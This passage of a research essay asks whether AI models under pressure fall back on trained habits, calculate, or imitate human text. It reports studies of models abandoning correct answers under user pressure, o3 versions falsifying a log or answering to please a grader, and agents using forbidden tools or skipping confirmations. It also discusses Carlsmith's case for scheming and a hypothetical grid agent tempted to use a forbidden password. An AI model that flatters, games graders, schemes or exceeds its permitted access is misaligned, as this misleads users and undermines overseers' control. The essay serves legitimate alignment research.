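One of those plans was to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and models folded in 83% of the conversations about it. Typically, the model warned the user twice, then apologized for dwelling on the risks when the user asked why it couldn't just be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in both of their runs, and seven folded nowhere else. Parikh accepts that many readers would find folding here reasonable, since the models had already given a warning and said nothing false. The newest models therefore hold firm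 on facts more reliably than they persist with advice. Parikh chose the second set of scenes because models disagreed on them, so the overall rates don't show how often models fold in ordinary use.

Parikh didn't compare these conversations with equally long ones in which the user stayed neutral, but Huang and Cai (2026) made such a comparison in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave a model a moral question and inserted a first answer on its behalf. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model answered again. They repeated this with 741 saved versions from different points in the training of 30 models.

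At the end of the first stage of training, the model OLMo-3 7B abandoned the inserted answer 46% of the time after a neutral remark and about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion. The neutral remark was the control, so the effect of pressure was the difference between the two rates, 24 percentage points. This effect rose to 59 points soon after the developers began to include examples of instructions in the training text.

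In most of the models, this tendency to yield was present before finetuning, which then strengthened it in some and weakened it in others. A model that gives up a correct answer may therefore be falling back on a default it learned in earlier training, even though it is failing to do what it was meant to do.

The way a user applies pressure matters even when the amount is the same. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested models on questions they had already answered correctly in two different wordings. They pushed a false answer by contradicting the model, insisting and appealing to authority. They sent these messages either one at a time or all together at the end, with the same number of chances for the model to respond. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model, adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the messages came one at a time. On 78 questions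 that three Qwen models all knew, the largest gave in 45 percentage points less often than the smallest.

Dutta and colleagues also took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in to a false answer, and asked the original question again. With the full conversation in context, the model answered correctly 16 times. When they replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it answered correctly 42 times. The model could still produce the right answer, but the earlier exchange made it less likely to do so. This is a kind of rigidity, though the model stuck to an answer it had just adopted rather than a well-learned one. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested the same way showed no reliable difference.

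## Would an AI system in a novel crisis fall back on what training reinforced?

In most tests of AI agents, the pressure came from a few messages or a rising target, and the tasks were fairly ordinary. But worries about AI risk often concern high-stakes situations unlike anything in a model's training. Suppose an AI agent runs the computers of an electricity company. One night, an unfamiliar kind of attack begins to shut down substations, and none of the agent's supervisors answers. The agent finds a password that would give it control of the whole grid, but its instructions forbid it to use passwords it hasn't been assigned.

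The agent might predict the outcome of each option and pick the one that best serves its goals, whatever those are (the calculation hypothesis). It might do whatever training reinforced most, such as running its usual checks and filing a report (the fallback hypothesis). Or it might behave as people or AI systems do in written accounts of such emergencies (the imitation hypothesis).

Watching the agent for one night wouldn't show which hypothesis was right. It might file a report because it expects someone to read it, because it always files reports, or because engineers in accident histories do. But the hypotheses disagree about which changes to the situation would alter its behavior:

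| Hypothesis | Should alter the behavior | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Reports can no longer reach anyone | The same facts arrive as a dramatic story instead of a dry log |
| Fallback | The usual alarm codes are missing | Reports can no longer reach anyone |
| Imitation | The same facts arrive as a dramatic story instead of a dry log | Training rewarded filing reports more often |

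Making the reports useless is a version of outcome devaluation, the test for habit.

### Why scheming depends on the answer

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training because it has calculated that doing so will help it or other AI systems gain power later. Good performance in training is therefore poor evidence of good motives, because a schemer would perform well too. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks, if the model has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

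His main argument is that power helps with a very wide range of goals, so models with many different goals would have a reason to perform well in training. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans, which may make it slower or worse at its tasks. Training might then select against schemers, and developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

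The condition about coherent goals matters most for a crisis. Carlsmith contrasts a model whose goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it with one whose behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and learned tastes. He compares the tangle to a bond trader's instincts, which work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but would work poorly in another market. He suspects that people are somewhere in between, and that even quite advanced models may be too. A schemer can't consist entirely of such instincts, because its good behavior has to depend on a calculation and it must be ready to drop that behavior when an opportunity comes.

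That opportunity would be a novel crisis. Training would have rewarded the schemer's good behavior many thousands of times and never a bid for power. If pressure strengthens reinforced behavior, the schemer might keep filing reports when it had planned to use the password. Carlsmith doesn't make this argument, but he allows that a schemer might follow old heuristics for a while even after a takeover.

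This is only partly reassuring, because people have messy motives and still seek power. Also, falling back on reinforced behavior is safe only if that behavior is safe. An agent rewarded in training mainly for finishing tasks might use the password just to get the substations running again.

### What training selects

Training can reinforce an action without instilling the goal its designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

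According to *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. The theory holds that human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" and that AI systems trained with rewards might acquire values in the same way. In their example, a baby enjoys some juice, and the experience strengthens whatever led to it. At first that is grabbing the pouch, then moving around to find it, and eventually picturing where it might be.

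On this view, how the electricity company's agent responded would depend on which familiar contexts the attack resembled. If it looked like an equipment fault, the agent would start repairs, and if it looked like a request for help with hacking, the agent might refuse to touch anything. But a learned value can also guide flexible behavior, since picturing where the juice might be is a simple kind of planning. Shard theory therefore predicts that a crisis could change which of the agent's values are active, not that the agent would act from plain habit. The 2024 essay objects that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning, as when someone who has decided to give up sugar comes to value juice less without having had a bad experience of it.

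*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) covers heuristics and calculation in one framework. In this framework, any pattern inside a model that affects its actions gains influence when those actions earn reward. Three different kinds of model could earn the maximum reward: one that aims at reward itself or something close to it, a schemer, and a "kludge" (a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behavior). They could look the same in training but behave very differently in a crisis.

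Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training will produce a very fragmented kludge, because it would do badly on new kinds of task. How much this matters depends on how varied the training tasks are. Suppose a set of heuristics earns 100 points on familiar kinds of task and 20 on new ones, while working out consequences earns 95 on both because it takes longer. Working out consequences then earns more on average only if more than about 6% of training tasks are of a new kind. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a kludge is good enough. They also note that current models stay fairly close to what they learned from text, partly because they never try some of the behavior that would earn more reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the framework leaves out how a model's own reflection might change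 its motives.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models act on what they expect to earn reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and finetuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders, the systems that score a model's answers, rewarded a compact style of Python code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

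If the first copy then used the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that wrote in one style out of habit would have a gap near zero. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, whether the late version kept a promise or falsified a log also depended far more on what it had learned about graders.

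More training with rewards thus made o3's behavior depend more on expected reward, the opposite of what one would expect from a growing habit. But this was a single training run, and the models had little reason to favor either coding style. Højmark and colleagues also didn't put them under pressure.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) also found signs of growing habit. When researchers replaced an agent's task partway through, agents with more finetuning on example answers persisted more with actions that no longer suited the task, at least in many of the settings. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a similar change in rats. Moderately trained rats stop pressing a lever for food that has been devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing it.

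The two kinds of training may therefore have opposite effects. Example answers show a model what to do in a context without requiring it to work out why, whereas rewards on varied tasks favor a model that can work out what will earn them. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and measures. If it holds, though, training may reinforce a routine in one model and a way of calculating in another.

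### Consistent and erratic errors

A model that pursued a hidden goal or repeated a strong habit should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model has to order crates for a warehouse, and the right number is 10. If it orders 13 every time, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it orders 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared error is still 9, but all from variance.

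Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance between attempts. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain it. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

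A crisis would probably require long reasoning and many actions, so these results are weak evidence against both a rigid habit and a coherent hidden goal. The evidence is weak because a model with a steady goal can still get erratic results on a task it can barely do, and because all the main measurements came from tasks with a known right answer. Some errors are also highly consistent, as when models looked for a trick in riddles that no longer had one. Errors may be consistent when something familiar triggers them and erratic otherwise. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate if training rewards the wrong thing.

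### Panic without hormones

A language model has no cortisol or adrenaline, so pressure can't affect it in the way those hormones affect people. But it does have a setting, called temperature, that works something like the "drive" in drive theory. The model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely word. Lowering the temperature increases the advantage of the dominant response, as raising drive does. However, developers or users set the temperature in advance, and an alarming message doesn't change it. The message changes the scores used to calculate the probabilities, and could favor an unusual response as easily as a practised one.

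Human writing is a more plausible source of human-like panic than reward in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Gemini's apparent panic in Pokémon fits this account. The panic seemed to make the model play worse, so training is unlikely to have rewarded it. The paper also cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of AI behavior to a model's training text. The resulting assistant behaved worse when the added descriptions were of bad behavior and better when they were of good behavior. This is the strongest evidence for imitation, because the researchers controlled which descriptions the training text included.

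However, imitation does not necessarily produce rigidity. Novels and news stories favor dramatic events, so a model that learned from them might improvise, as Dodge did at Mann Gulch, or seize control, as AI systems often do in fiction.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model only runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant only while that serves them, so it might drop the role in an extreme, unfamiliar situation. In between, a simple mechanism selects the character and may fail outside the situations it was trained for. They think the existing evidence does little to decide between these views. They expect that much more post-training could weaken their account, although they saw no sign of this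 in 2025.

A human-like reaction in a model is also weak evidence that the model shares a psychological process with people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a trauma and fell after it read a relaxation text. A model that only predicted how people answer such questions would give the same results. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced similar states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

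They recommend inducing a state through the consequences of a machine's own actions, such as tools that fail, rather than through text that describes the state. An experiment by Olsson and Phelps shows that this difference matters in people. Some participants received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told about it. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly, but only the first two reacted when it appeared too briefly to notice. An agent that imitates written panic might likewise react to a vivid account of failing substations but not to a bare list of error codes.

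Models vary widely in how rigid they are, whereas they should all resemble people if they simply inherited rigidity from human text. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people in a game where players tend to stick with a goal long after a better one is available. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more.

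### Which response is dominant?

The fallback hypothesis predicts nothing until someone specifies which response is dominant. In the water-jar task, experimenters know the dominant response because they have participants practice it. An AI model has been trained in many ways, so its dominant response could be, for example, refusing, completing the task, passing the test or reasoning at length. An agent at the electricity company would not use the password if it fell back on refusing, but might if it fell back on completing tasks. If it fell back on passing tests, it might decide that the emergency was an evaluation and do whatever it thought the grader wanted.

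Højmark and colleagues give an example in which two of these responses conflict. A late version of a model was asked for a random odd number and also received a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4. This looks like a departure from training if the dominant response is to do what the user asks, but a return to it if that response is to satisfy the grader. As with the men at Mann Gulch, a researcher who decides afterwards which response was dominant can make either result fit the theory.

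A better approach is to run a calm version of the same situation many times beforehand and treat the most common response as dominant. Even then, small details can matter. In PropensityBench, agents used forbidden tools much more often when the tools had harmless-sounding names.

Of the responses an AI system might fall back on, reasoning makes the fallback and calculation hypotheses hardest to tell apart. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that follow long deliberation, so deliberation may be the most practised behavior these models have. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task, and all the agents settled into cycles of reflecting and planning. The software ran them in repeated cycles, which may have encouraged this. If deliberation is a reinforced response, both hypotheses predict that an agent under pressure will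 start working out consequences. A schemer would then be as able to calculate in a crisis as at any other time.

The two hypotheses still differ on what happens when deliberation stops being useful. If another substation failed with every minute of deliberation and one option was clearly good enough, a goal-directed agent would stop deliberating and act, while an agent that deliberated out of habit would continue.

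Text that looks like reasoning doesn't always guide action. The agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity* could acknowledge that they had no usable description of their task, yet continue with plausible-looking steps. For models trained heavily with rewards, the most likely outcome is probably that they deliberate, but about an aim that training made prominent, such as satisfying a grader.

### A devaluation test under pressure

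Researchers could test for habit without interpreting a model's reasoning. Suppose they train a model to run a simulated warehouse, where sending a parcel north earns red credits and sending one south earns blue credits. Each parcel costs a small fee to send, and the model can always decline. After the model has practised both actions equally, the researchers make red credits worthless. They then test the model without telling it the results of its actions, as in the experiments on people. A goal-directed model should stop sending parcels north and keep sending them south.

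The researchers would pressure half of a set of identical copies with messages about mounting losses, deadlines and replacement. The other half would get neutral messages of the same length, with the same number of turns and tool errors. PropensityBench lacked such a control, which matters because a long run can change behavior by itself. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), for instance, agents that had spent longer on an intermediate goal moved further from their assigned one.

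These hypothetical results show what the researchers should look for:

| Condition | Parcels sent for blue credits | Parcels sent for worthless red credits | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 10% | Goal-directed control |
| Pressure, possible result | 90% | 50% | A shift toward habit |
| Pressure, possible result | 50% | 10% | Fewer useful parcels sent, but no shift toward habit |
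| Pressure, possible result | 90% | 10% | No effect |

Pressure reduces the gap between the two actions from 80 points to 40 in both the second and third rows, but only the second row shows a model repeating an action that has lost its value. Researchers who reported only the gap would miss that difference.

The experiment would fail if the calm copies kept sending parcels north, much as the replications of the Bochum experiments failed when unstressed people didn't respond to devaluation. It would be risky to choose outcomes based only on a model's stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on essays, translations and other texts. Each pair of prompts differed only in what success would bring, such as saving lives in one country or another, and judges compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced which. The models' preferences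 did not reliably improve their work. Credits that earned reward during training are a safer choice of outcome.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests another way to devalue an outcome. It proposes satisfying an AI's harmless preferences, much as food satisfies hunger, so that the AI has no reason to escape human control to fulfill them. This would work in the experiment only if the model had a preference strong enough to affect its actions.

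Copies under pressure might also keep sending parcels north because they have lost track of which credits count. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. The researchers should therefore ask the copies which credits still count, and give them an equally difficult choice they have never practised.

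To test for imitation, researchers could present the same losses to some copies of the model as a dramatic story and to others as bare figures. Schulz and Scheuber suggest also asking other models to predict how a person and a model would each respond. If those models predicted the shift toward habit, the researchers couldn't rule out that the pressured copies were only continuing a familiar kind of text.

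Existing studies contain parts of this experiment. Højmark and colleagues changed what models expected to earn reward, and *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity* replaced the task, but neither compared calm and pressured runs. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a practised response in an emergency. Users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents kept a memory of those sessions. The agents later skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks as well. This looks like a habit carried into a crisis, but the agents may have been following what they took to be the user's wishes.

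A shift toward habit in the warehouse game wouldn't rule out scheming, because a model that handles parcels rigidly could still be flexible in seeking power. If pressured copies adapted as well as calm ones, they would have the kind of control that scheming requires, though not necessarily a motive for it. Because the game's stakes are low, a schemer would have little reason to hide its flexibility, so the result would be fairly easy to trust. But the low stakes also mean the result would be weak evidence of how the model would act if it had a real chance to gain power.
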